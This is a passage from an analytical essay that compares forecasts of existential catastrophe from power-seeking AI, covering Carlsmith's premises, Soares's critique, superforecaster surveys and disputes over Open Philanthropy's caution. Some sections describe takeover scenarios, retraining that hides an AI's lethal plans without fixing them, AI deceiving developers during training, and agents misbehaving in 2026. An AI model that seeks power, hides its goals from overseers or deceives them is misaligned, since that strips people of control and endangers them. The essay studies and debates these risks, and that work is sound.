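P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775s.

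| Chance of surviving without all three conditions (s) | Total chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 92% |

The answer depends mostly on s, which Soares's list does not help estimate. The example is a good warning about framing, but it does not support any particular level of risk.

Carlsmith offered an even shorter argument of his own. He supposes that AGI arrives by 2070 and asks how probable it is that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right that doom is then very likely. This avoids a long chain of premises but leaves out every reason for believing or doubting their view.

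In a later post, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% and gave a much fuller list of what would have to go right. The state of the world must allow somebody to use AGI to prevent disaster. Researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation that reaches AGI first must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, without leaking its technology. He breaks each of these down into several further requirements.

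He expected readers to accuse him of the same fallacy in reverse, and he agreed that the requirements are correlated. They depend on how competent humanity is, so solving one is evidence that people can solve the others. He said that however many requirements he adds, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. This is a good answer to the charge of careless multiplication. It also means his forecast depends mainly on a single judgement about humanity's competence, for which he cites the American government's handling of COVID-19.

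A commenter, titotal, pointed out that the list omits an important assumption, that an early AI which turned against people would defeat them. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied with reasons to believe it, such as that only about a year passed between an AI's first win against a professional Go player and a professional's last win against the best AI. Even if Bensinger is right, titotal had found a hidden step of the kind Carlsmith warned about.

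### One failure among many developers

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, thought that Carlsmith's question, how a disaster would come about, leads readers to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, getting out of control. Lifland would ask how likely humanity is to reach the situation it needs, in which dangerous systems no longer threaten it because nobody is going to release one. The answer depends on every company and government able to build such a system, so a probability that sounds too confident for one developer can be reasonable for all of them together. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 65%, the same as for the ten routes to disaster described earlier.

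Carlsmith was wary of making a good future the target of the forecast, because the forecast would then have to cover people misusing obedient AI, disappointing futures without any catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which no one deploys systems that would disempower it, and that he could have made this clearer. Lifland answered that a forecaster can ignore the disappointing futures and still ask which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

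Carlsmith accounted for careless developers, and the pressure they put on the others, in his 65% for premise 4. The objection is that readers may still give these developers too little weight when they estimate one premise at a time. Lifland used the same six premises and reached 30%, which suggests that the format doesn't force a low total. His numbers for the first and last premises were identical to Carlsmith's, so the whole difference came from the middle four.

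### The argument over premise 2

Years after the report appeared, Yudkowsky cited it as an example of bad reasoning in a comment on the LessWrong post *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He said that its 5% estimate had involved "only an 80% chance anyone would even try" to build agentic AI. Another commenter pointed out that the 80% is the probability of strong incentives, not the probability that anybody will try, and that it applies to APS systems, a much narrower category than agentic AI. Yudkowsky accepted the correction and explained that he had been writing on his phone.

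The commenter who corrected him still thought Carlsmith's report committed the multiple-stage fallacy, because AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. This commenter would have given premise 2 about 90%. A third participant thought even that was too low and offered to bet on it, suggesting that spending of more than $1 billion a year on building APS systems should count as a strong incentive. This participant argued that people were already trying to build such systems and that almost any definition of a strong incentive would be met.

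The first commenter had meant something much larger than $1 billion, and thought that by the time APS systems become feasible, a different kind of AI, perhaps one without an accurate picture of how power works, might do the same jobs better. On reflection, this commenter moved to about 95%, depending on the definition, so much of the disagreement was about the meaning of "strong".

Yudkowsky's misreading made Carlsmith's number for this premise look absurd, but raising the actual number would have little effect on the total. Going from 80% to 95% would bring the estimate to 6.1%, and certainty would bring it to 6.4%. The first commenter makes a stronger criticism, that a catastrophe doesn't require this premise at all. Carlsmith's three-premise version already leaves it out.

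### From 5% to 77%

Carlsmith's and Soares's numbers are easiest to compare in the short version. The last column shows what Carlsmith's total of 4.6% would become if he replaced one of his numbers with Soares's and kept the rest.

| Premise in the short version | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total with this one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 6% |
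| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| The dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 22% |

Timelines account for the least of the difference between Soares's estimate and Carlsmith's. Soares thought the remaining gap between AI and human abilities was plausibly smaller than the one AI had closed since 1970. He also thought experts could no longer name specific obstacles, as they had before AI mastered image recognition and Go. Carlsmith replied that fifty years of progress in neuroscience may have left researchers less than halfway to emulating a brain. The date still matters to Soares's estimate because most of the chance of survival he allows comes from AI taking longer than he expects. He would give much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

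Soares expects only a short time between the first sufficiently capable AGI and the first disastrous deployment, and thinks people will fail to solve alignment in that time, though he does not assume that it is extraordinarily hard. He also doubts that a system will need to look very safe before somebody uses it. In one of his scenarios, developers find their AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans stop appearing, which hides the problem without fixing it. Carlsmith thought that the head of a laboratory who saw such plans would react much more strongly. He expected developers to spend years working with APS systems, learning from limited deployments and withdrawing systems that misbehaved. He also gave some weight to alignment being fairly easy, so that an AI mostly does what its developers train it to do.

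A commenter on Soares's review, whose own view was close to Carlsmith's, found it plausible that training would produce dangerous goals but could not see how anyone could be confident enough to give numbers like 95%. The case for expecting such goals relied on intuition, simple models and analogies with evolution, and it concerned systems that nobody yet knew how to build. Avoiding the multiple-stage fallacy doesn't remove the need for evidence that the probability at each stage is high.

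Soares and Carlsmith differ most on whether a failure would become a catastrophe. Soares thought few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so the world probably wouldn't get a warning on that scale. If it did, he expected people to waste it. He called COVID-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments would still not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, and expected this to lead to research bans and even threats of war. Soares conceded that such an event might change minds, but thought it too unlikely to count on.

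The method explains some of the gap between the six-premise estimate and 77%. If we doubled the probability of premise 5 to allow for correlation, then doubled the total to allow for missing routes, the estimate would rise to about 20%. Both corrections are generous, and the result is still far below 77%. Carlsmith's later increase to more than 10% is consistent with the method having made his first estimate too low, since he had come to see his old numbers as overconfident.

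Carlsmith said his estimate was lower than Soares's because he gave more weight to hopeful possibilities on many separate questions, and that "this adds up". Soares would call that reasoning an example of the fallacy. The doubts add up if they are about independent facts, but several of them depend on whether AI abilities jump suddenly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a sudden jump a 30% chance. The forecaster thinks the second and third premises in the table are each 90% likely if the jump happens, and 20% and 10% likely respectively if progress is gradual. Multiplying the overall probabilities of these two premises by Carlsmith's 65% for timelines gives a risk of 9%, while working through the two cases separately gives 17%. Multiplying the overall probabilities therefore nearly halves the estimate, but correcting this mistake still leaves the forecaster's estimate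 well below Soares's. If the forecaster became certain of a sudden jump and adopted Soares's 85% for timelines, the estimate would rise to 69%.

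## Evidence from forecasters and from events since 2021

If splitting an argument into stages lowers people's estimates, the same people should give a higher probability when they estimate the conclusion directly. Carlsmith's premises allow a rough test, because more than thirty reviewers and forecasters have assigned probabilities to them, and most also gave an overall probability.

### Twenty-one superforecasters

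The largest group came from Good Judgment, a company that supplies forecasts from superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) describes the exercise, which Open Philanthropy paid for. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment listed as AI experts, reviewed Carlsmith's report. Each worked alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and others could join in, and it collected final answers in May 2023.

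| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 (median) | After discussion, 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of human power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
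| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In 2023 the overall estimate was about five times the product, which looks like the gap Yudkowsky predicted, but in 2022 it was only a third of the product. Both gaps could come from using medians. Suppose one forecaster gives two stages 10% and 90%, another gives them 90% and 10%, and a third gives them 50% each. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each stage is 50%, and multiplying those medians gives 25%, even though no forecaster has made a mistake.

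The individual answers from 2022 are a better test. The survey told forecasters about the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether their product differed much from the probability they would have given directly. Thirteen of the 21 gave an overall figure that matches the product of their own six numbers, apart from rounding. They may have just multiplied, in which case they made no separate estimate to compare. Four gave a clearly different number:

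| Forecaster | Product of the six premises | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Four respondents answered partly in words or gave two sets of numbers. Of the other four, three gave a higher probability directly than their answers on the six premises implied, as Yudkowsky would expect, and two of the differences are enormous. But four people are very few, and some of them may have included catastrophes that don't require all six premises.

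The superforecasters' total was low mainly because they gave premise 5 a probability of only 5%, so a reluctance to give extreme probabilities does not explain it. They gave the first three premises a joint probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, and with his numbers for the last three premises their total would have been 10.3%. They could still have made the other mistake that Yudkowsky describes, of failing to imagine how bad things must already be in a world where AI has done a trillion dollars of damage.

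Good Judgment also asked some simpler questions. The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. If AGI arrived by then, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together, these imply a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe, which is higher than their 1% for the six-premise argument, but the deadline is 130 years later. Carlsmith noticed that the same group gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. The definitions differ, so the answers are consistent, but he wondered whether the difference justified such a large gap.

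The results lowered Carlsmith's estimate only slightly. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on distant questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. But he accepted that he had to lower his estimate a little, because higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in his view. He was particularly reluctant to defer to them on premise 6 because he regards it as largely a question of ethics.

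### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy had earlier sought reviews from philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, and twelve of them allowed it to publish their numbers. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002% to Soares's figure of more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise:

| Reviewer | Premise 1 | Premise 3 | Premise 5 | Product of all six | Overall estimate |
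|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 11% | 12% |
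| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 44% | 65% |

Kokotajlo, who had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern, is the only one of the nine whose overall estimate differs much from the product of his premise probabilities. His overall estimate is about one and a half times that product. Lifland put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%, compared with 30% for the six premises, so in his view the routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out added at most about a third to the risk.

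Thorstad's estimate is a million times smaller than Lifland's, mostly because of premises 3 and 5. If he had given each of them Carlsmith's 40% and kept his other numbers, his total would have been about 0.7%. He doubted that AI systems with a wide range of goals would seek power at all. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) still argues that the leading defences of the claim that they would fail to establish a strong enough version of it. His disagreement with Carlsmith does not depend on how many stages the argument has.

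Of the 15 correlations between the reviewers' premises, 13 were positive. Its author gave this finding almost no weight, and the way it was calculated is another reason to discount it. Soares had answered a shorter set of questions, so the calculation split each of his two 95% answers evenly among the premises it covered. That gave him between 97% and 99% on five premises. In such a small group, one reviewer with uniformly high numbers makes every pair of premises look more closely related.

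Aschenbrenner's review shows that careful conditioning on earlier premises can make a later premise less likely. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he argued that people would notice an AI with terrible goals and would probably stop it. An AI that did take over would therefore be more likely to have goals that were only slightly wrong, and the result might be tolerable, like a disfavoured political party winning power. For this and other reasons, he gave premise 6 only 50%. Carlsmith disagreed because he expected most takeovers to happen despite people's efforts to prevent them. He also thought that an AI pursuing slightly wrong goals to the extreme could still produce a terrible future.

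Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, entered his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. In the Alignment Newsletter (2021), he wrote that he had probably set premise 4 too low and would now say about 4% instead of 3%. Yudkowsky would predict a correction in this direction, since estimating premise 4 requires imagining that three earlier premises have come true.

### Forecasters who estimated the total directly

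Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Lifland co-founded, estimated the overall risk directly instead of stage by stage. Most of its members had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report, and they had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Eleven of them then estimated the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe comes first. Their estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%, and the combined estimate was 25% (Samotsvety 2022). To combine them, the group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

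This is 25 times the 1% that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave for the six premises, though the deadline is thirty years later. The two groups also disagreed when they estimated the risk directly. Samotsvety put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI arrives by 2070, while the superforecasters' corresponding figure was 6%. Samotsvety counted every existential catastrophe that AI might cause, and the superforecasters counted only loss of control. Even so, Carlsmith's format probably doesn't explain the sixfold gap, because neither group used it for these estimates.

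Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap. Samotsvety had recruited some members through social connections, and it published a separate combined answer from the five who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Their answer to the same question was 23%, lower than the full group's but still nearly four times the superforecasters'.

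Superforecasters also gave low probabilities in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran to get people with different views to debate such risks. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was about 2%, compared with 12% for experts in the field. A participant who commented on Carlsmith's page said that most superforecasters had not engaged deeply with the arguments and that hardly any debate had taken place.

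A later project brought together a small group of people worried about AI and a small group of sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for a longer debate. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two sides ended at 20% and 0.12%, close to where they had started. The worried group cared most about evidence of how alignment research would go, while the sceptics cared about evidence on lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. They disagreed less about the risk over much longer periods. The gap between 20% and 0.12%, from people answering the same direct question, is far larger than most of the gaps between staged and direct estimates.

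Other researchers have turned Carlsmith's premises into a formal model. In *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, people who discussed the model agreed with Soares that its structure is biased towards optimism. They thought a conjunctive argument for survival like his would be biased towards pessimism, so they advised against simply switching to one. They recommended giving equal weight to the model and to outside evidence such as market interest rates, which they took as a sign of lower risk.

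### What experiments show about compound events

Psychologists have studied how people judge combinations of events, and some of their best-known results go against Yudkowsky. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, let people choose between bets. One paid out if a single marble from a bag was red, when half the marbles in the bag were red. Another paid out if seven draws in a row were red, from a bag in which 90% of the marbles were red and each marble went back before the next draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is slightly lower:

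0.9⁷ = 0.48.

They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red marbles, though that bet wins 52% of the time. A common explanation is that people start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little for the number of draws. They therefore overestimate the chance that everything on a list will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one thing will.

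Experts make related mistakes. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe a test of 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations, although both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

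These results suggest that when a direct estimate is higher than the product of the stages, the direct estimate may be the one that is wrong. Kokotajlo's product of 44% could be closer to the truth than his direct estimate of 65%.

Experiments on "unpacking" an event into several possibilities give Yudkowsky more support. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students what share of deaths had natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Another group gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other causes separately. The true shares were 92% natural and 8% unnatural, so unpacking made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the one for unnatural causes less accurate.

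Adelstein lists five things that might prevent a catastrophe. Unpacking safety in this way could make it look more likely than a single question would. Soares's list of ways to fail could likewise make ruin look more likely. The effect of Carlsmith's premises is less clear, because they are the steps of one route to catastrophe, and a reader has to work out what would make each of them false.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found evidence in *Fault Trees* (1978) that people overlook causes left off a list. People who saw a full diagram of reasons a car might not start attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several branches for another group, that share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Someone who works through Carlsmith's list could similarly give too little thought to catastrophes that don't fit it, although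 the routes Carlsmith could think of outside the list seemed fairly minor.

No participant in these experiments had to estimate a chain of conditional probabilities about something unfamiliar, so the experiments do not measure the error Yudkowsky emphasises most, which is failing to imagine how much several surprises would change one's mind.

### If the first two premises are nearly certain

Events since 2021 have made the first two premises much easier to judge. By December 2026, companies were selling AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best systems outperformed leading human experts at some of what Carlsmith counts as advanced capability, including parts of scientific research and hacking.

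Strategic awareness is harder to establish, because a model may be able to explain why an AI would benefit from avoiding shutdown without using that knowledge in its own plans. Still, premise 1 gives developers until 2070, and they have already built systems that meet much of the definition. A probability close to 100% now seems reasonable unless a ban or disaster stops development.

The incentives in premise 2 are also plain. Spending on AI agents is far above the $1 billion a year that one LessWrong commenter had proposed as the test of a strong incentive. Some doubt remains about whether customers will need systems that understand power over people, but an agent that can run a company or negotiate a contract needs a good model of how people and institutions behave. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving Carlsmith's other numbers alone gives

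1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099,

or about 10%.

Carlsmith's last four probabilities already assume that the first two premises are true, so learning that they are true should not by itself raise the other four, although the way they came true can. If APS systems arrive around 2030 instead of 2060, researchers have less time to learn how to make them safe, which should raise the probability of premise 3. There is also more time before 2070 for something to go wrong.

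Suppose, for illustration, that Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 assumed twenty years of exposure with the same risk each year, or about 5% a year. Starting in 2026 would give 44 years and raise the probability to

1 − 0.35^(44/20) = 0.90.

The total would then be about 14%. A constant yearly risk is unrealistic, since people would learn from failures and the systems would become more capable. But an early start still matters when the premises have a fixed deadline.

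The reviewers' estimates give little support for trusting the pessimists more if advanced AI arrives early, because the reviewers who thought premise 1 likely disagreed about the overall risk. Of the six reviewers, out of twelve, who gave premise 1 at least 75%, three put the overall risk at 12% or more and three put it at 2% or less. The reviewer most confident about premise 1, an anonymous computer scientist who gave it more than 99%, put the overall risk below 0.001%.

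Among the reviewers, events have most contradicted David Wallace, who gave premise 1 a probability of 10%, and Aschenbrenner, who gave it 25%. Aschenbrenner had expected long-range planning to be much harder for AI than human-level use of language. If he now accepted the first two premises, his estimate would rise from 0.5% to 2.6%. Lifland's would rise from 30% to 51%, and the superforecasters' from 1% to about 1.4%. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if everyone agreed about timelines and incentives.

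### Alignment and the trillion-dollar threshold

The evidence on premise 3 is more mixed, because the premise is that safe systems will be *much* harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as believing that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. This admission from someone at a leading developer counts against the hope that ordinary commercial work would solve the problem along the way. It doesn't show how much harder safe systems are to build, because a problem can be unsolved without being especially difficult.

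Pachocki also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards, and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Sloan saw an industry consensus forming around a slower pace. If companies acted on it, premises 4 and 5 would become less likely, because developers would have responded before a very large disaster instead of after one. But agreeing on a slowdown is much harder than calling for one, especially when each developer fears that the others will continue.

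AI agents misbehaved several times in 2026, but no known incident caused damage close to the $1 trillion threshold. Ordinary mistakes, such as deleting a company's files after misunderstanding a command, would not count towards it.

Small failures make premise 4 less likely only if developers respond by fixing the underlying problem rather than hiding it. The absence of a trillion-dollar disaster so far is very weak evidence. Even at the 5% annual risk in the example above, a forecaster would expect 19 years out of 20 to pass without one, and the risk was presumably lower when the systems were less capable.

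Carlsmith has not published a new probability for each premise. In his farewell essay of November 2025, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits, without naming a date. He also said he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic. His 2021 figures give almost 10% if the first two premises are treated as certain, so an estimate in the low double digits would hardly require changing the other four.

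## Institutional caution and the critics' own forecasts

In a comment on the 2026 LessWrong discussion of Cotra's report, Yudkowsky offered an explanation for the two reports' figures that doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He wrote that any bureaucracy can get somebody to produce 169 pages of equations and graphs, and that this person will "very sincerely" reach a conclusion that doesn't shock the bureaucracy. He retold an old story about a retired engineer who fixes a machine by making one chalk mark and bills $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. In this analogy, the pages correspond to the $5 mark. In his view, only valid steps and a correct answer matter, so a reader who finds a long report more impressive than a dialogue is paying attention to the wrong thing.

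He had described how this might happen in a comment on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. People who say "AGI in 2050, 5% risk" sound reasonable and fit in at the funder's social gatherings, he argued, so the group fills up with people who believe this. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* he called the staff earnest but their beliefs "ultimately self-serving". He wrote that it is hard to keep what pleases funders and friends from shaping one's views, and that the staff had not treated this as a hard problem.

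A commenter on Alexander's 2026 article suggested that if Cotra had put the right rate of algorithmic progress into her model, she might have adjusted another input until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter noticed that Cotra and Carlsmith had both revised their estimates in the direction that opinion around them was moving, and that Cotra attributed her revision mostly to thinking and conversation rather than to events. Alexander replied that Cotra had used the only study of algorithmic progress then available, which left her little freedom, and that looking into the details had made him less suspicious. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 update had shortened the timeline without changing that input, so she must have had freedom with other inputs.

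This shows she could have steered the model towards a comfortable date, but not that she did. Both revisions also came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which changed far more minds. The commenter admitted that the theory is very hard to falsify.

### Adjusting for the burden of proof

The best written evidence for the charge comes from Karnofsky. In his December 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, he said that he and Cotra were both inclined to adjust their timelines "in a conservative direction", for generic "burden of proof" reasons, rather than accept the dates that seemed most reasonable from the report alone. He did this more than she did, and his median was around 2060, eight years after the model's.

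A burden of proof is useful in a courtroom, where one side has to persuade, but a forecast has no side that wins by default. If the evidence makes 2052 the best guess, moving to 2060 improves the forecast only if there is some further reason to expect a delay. The frequent failure of dramatic predictions about technology may be such a reason, but a forecaster should count it only once, like any other evidence. It is also unclear why a later date is the conservative choice, since an engineer who designs a flood wall conservatively assumes high water, which is more like assuming that AI will arrive early.

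Yudkowsky had written a similar argument for Humbali, the character who thinks doubt should always make the forecast date later, and had said that Open Philanthropy did not argue that way. Karnofsky's adjustment comes fairly close to that argument.

Cotra also assumed slower algorithmic progress than her main source reported, and gave technical reasons for doing so. By the simplified calculation used earlier, this made her date about four years later. But another of her choices made the date earlier. She gave a 10% chance that every anchor was too low, though she thought 25% was defensible. Using 25% and reducing the other weights in proportion would have cut the model's probability of transformative AI by 2052 from 50% to about 42%.

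Carlsmith also made a rough downward adjustment for the general doubts described earlier, and a reader can't tell how much it lowered the 5%. But one of those doubts was that he and his colleagues might be biased towards more concern. He included himself because he had chosen to write the report and to work on existential risk at Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky's chalk-mark criticism of where the effort went is fair, because Cotra's most consequential error was in the input she had researched least. One defender of her report, replying to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, was uneasy about another important step, the comparison between natural and human technologies, which rested on an eight-page document. The defender wanted more examples and a check on whether the comparison gives similar results for the technology of 1950 and 2000.

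Even so, Yudkowsky offered no alternative value for the algorithmic input, which he questioned with his examples of GPT-2 and Go. Hobbhahn offered one in 2022 by working through the report, which Yudkowsky thought people should discard.

### Which answer would have been comfortable

The charge also depends on which conclusions Open Philanthropy would have found comfortable. A funder with a programme on AI risk has some interest in believing that AI is dangerous and near, because otherwise the programme would be a waste of money. Even a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 would have startled most people in 2020.

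Yudkowsky rejects small probabilities of early arrival as a defence. He compares them to a scene on a sinking ship, where one man is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats and some passengers are starting to listen. Then someone in a more expensive suit announces that, according to expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week. The analogy is effective if the ship is visibly sinking, but people disagreed about whether it was.

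Several replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* cast doubt on its account of the social pressure. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord had asked well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to each draw a probability curve for when AGI would arrive. Eight of them had medians of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that some of Open Philanthropy's close advisers expected AGI within ten to twenty years, and that people around the organisation generally had shorter timelines than Cotra's report. Someone trying to please these people would have chosen a date before 2052.

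Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who posts as lukeprog, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to think that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He thought he differed from Yudkowsky mainly over how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology in poorly understood circumstances, and much less over what people feel able to say in public. Doubt of this kind is a respectable reason to give a lower probability of catastrophe, but it is hard to separate from social pressure, which could also move a person from their own reasoning to a more cautious overall view.

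Private and public views may have differed for another reason. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but did not want to say so openly, because they feared drawing others to AI without convincing them it was dangerous. If this is accurate, some of the public caution was strategy rather than self-deception. However, the account relies on one unnamed person's memory, and the talk took place two years before Cotra's report.

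### Prizes for disagreement

Open Philanthropy invited criticism more openly than most funders do. It paid for outside reviews of Carlsmith's report and published estimates as high as Soares's. In March 2023 it offered $225,000 for essays on two questions from Schukraft's announcement: how likely AGI is by 2043, and how likely it is that loss of control over AGI causes an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070.

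Most of the six winning essays argued for later AI or less risk. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. A $37,500 second prize went to David Wheaton for arguing that an AI is less than 1% likely, by default, to behave well in training in order to deceive its developers. The organisation also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament, in which superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a low probability. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the organisation's view of AI.

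The prizes show that the funder would pay people to argue that it was wrong, but they do little to answer Yudkowsky, who thought it was wrong in the opposite direction from the winners. In the comments on *Announcing the Winners*, Schukraft said it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the funder, because the contest had looked for the best challenges to the funder's views. That follows only if the best challenges had to come from the sceptical side. He also wrote that the essays had not moved the judges' views "a ton" and that other staff might have picked different winners. A contest held after the release of ChatGPT is also weak evidence of how the organisation treated dissent in 2020.

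### Whether the reports changed any grants

Yudkowsky's larger complaint is that the two reports influenced who got money. He bases this on his memory of what staff told him, including that MIRI should address these views if it wanted funding.

Replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* dispute how much Open Philanthropy's beliefs affected its decisions more than what those beliefs were. A researcher with some inside knowledge agreed that its view in about 2020 was roughly a thirty-year median timeline and a 10% chance of ruin, but thought this made little difference to grants for technical research. Funders have more influence in worlds where AI arrives soon or the danger is high, so they tend to choose projects that would help in those worlds, even if they think such worlds are unlikely. According to another reply, decisions had depended strongly on how good a grant looked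 if timelines were under thirty years or the risk of ruin was above 10%.

The first of these researchers had also worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, and remembered asking a staff member for the organisation's view on a question. The staff member refused to share it, so that grantees would not shape their beliefs to match it.

Nearly all of this is recollection, and very little public evidence shows that either report caused or blocked a particular grant. The argument about early and dangerous worlds makes sense for technical research but applies less well to public campaigning, where a funder that doubts the message has an obvious reason not to pay for it. The researcher knew nothing about how Open Philanthropy had treated such proposals, and remembered few that were ready for funding in 2020.

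Davidson's report gave shorter timelines only two months after ChatGPT's release, but the timing is less suspicious than it looks. The same researcher pointed out that these reports usually took more than a year and went through a long expert review. An organisation as slow and timid as the theory supposes could hardly have changed its mind, approved the report and polished it in two months.

### What Yudkowsky put on record

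Yudkowsky has made fewer numerical forecasts than the people he criticises, but some of his statements can be checked. Most of the statements in the table come from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

| Year | Statement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Self-improving AI surpasses humanity in about 2020, and a war fought with nanotechnology comes before 2015 | Both wrong |
| 2017 | A bet that pays off for him if non-aligned AI ends the world before 2030 | Open |
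| 2021 | His median date for AGI is well before 2050 | Open, but looking good |
| 2021 | The exact GPT design, scaled up, stalls at about GPT-4's level | Never tested literally, but misleading about what followed |
| 2021 | "Mixture of experts", a way to build a network from specialised parts, probably goes nowhere | Wrong |
| 2021 | More than a 16% chance that AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | It happened |

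He asks readers not to use the 1999 forecasts against his later arguments, but it is fair to cite them as a reminder that he, too, has been badly wrong in public.

The bet is with the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers the worry fanciful. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if non-aligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the optimist has to pay first because nobody could collect after the world ended. The world does not count as ended if people are still alive on the Earth's surface.

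It is tempting to read the two-to-one terms as a 50% chance of doom by 2030, but Yudkowsky has the use of the money for thirteen years. If he can earn a real return of r a year, he breaks even when the chance of doom is p, where

100 × (1 + r)¹³ = 200 × (1 − p).

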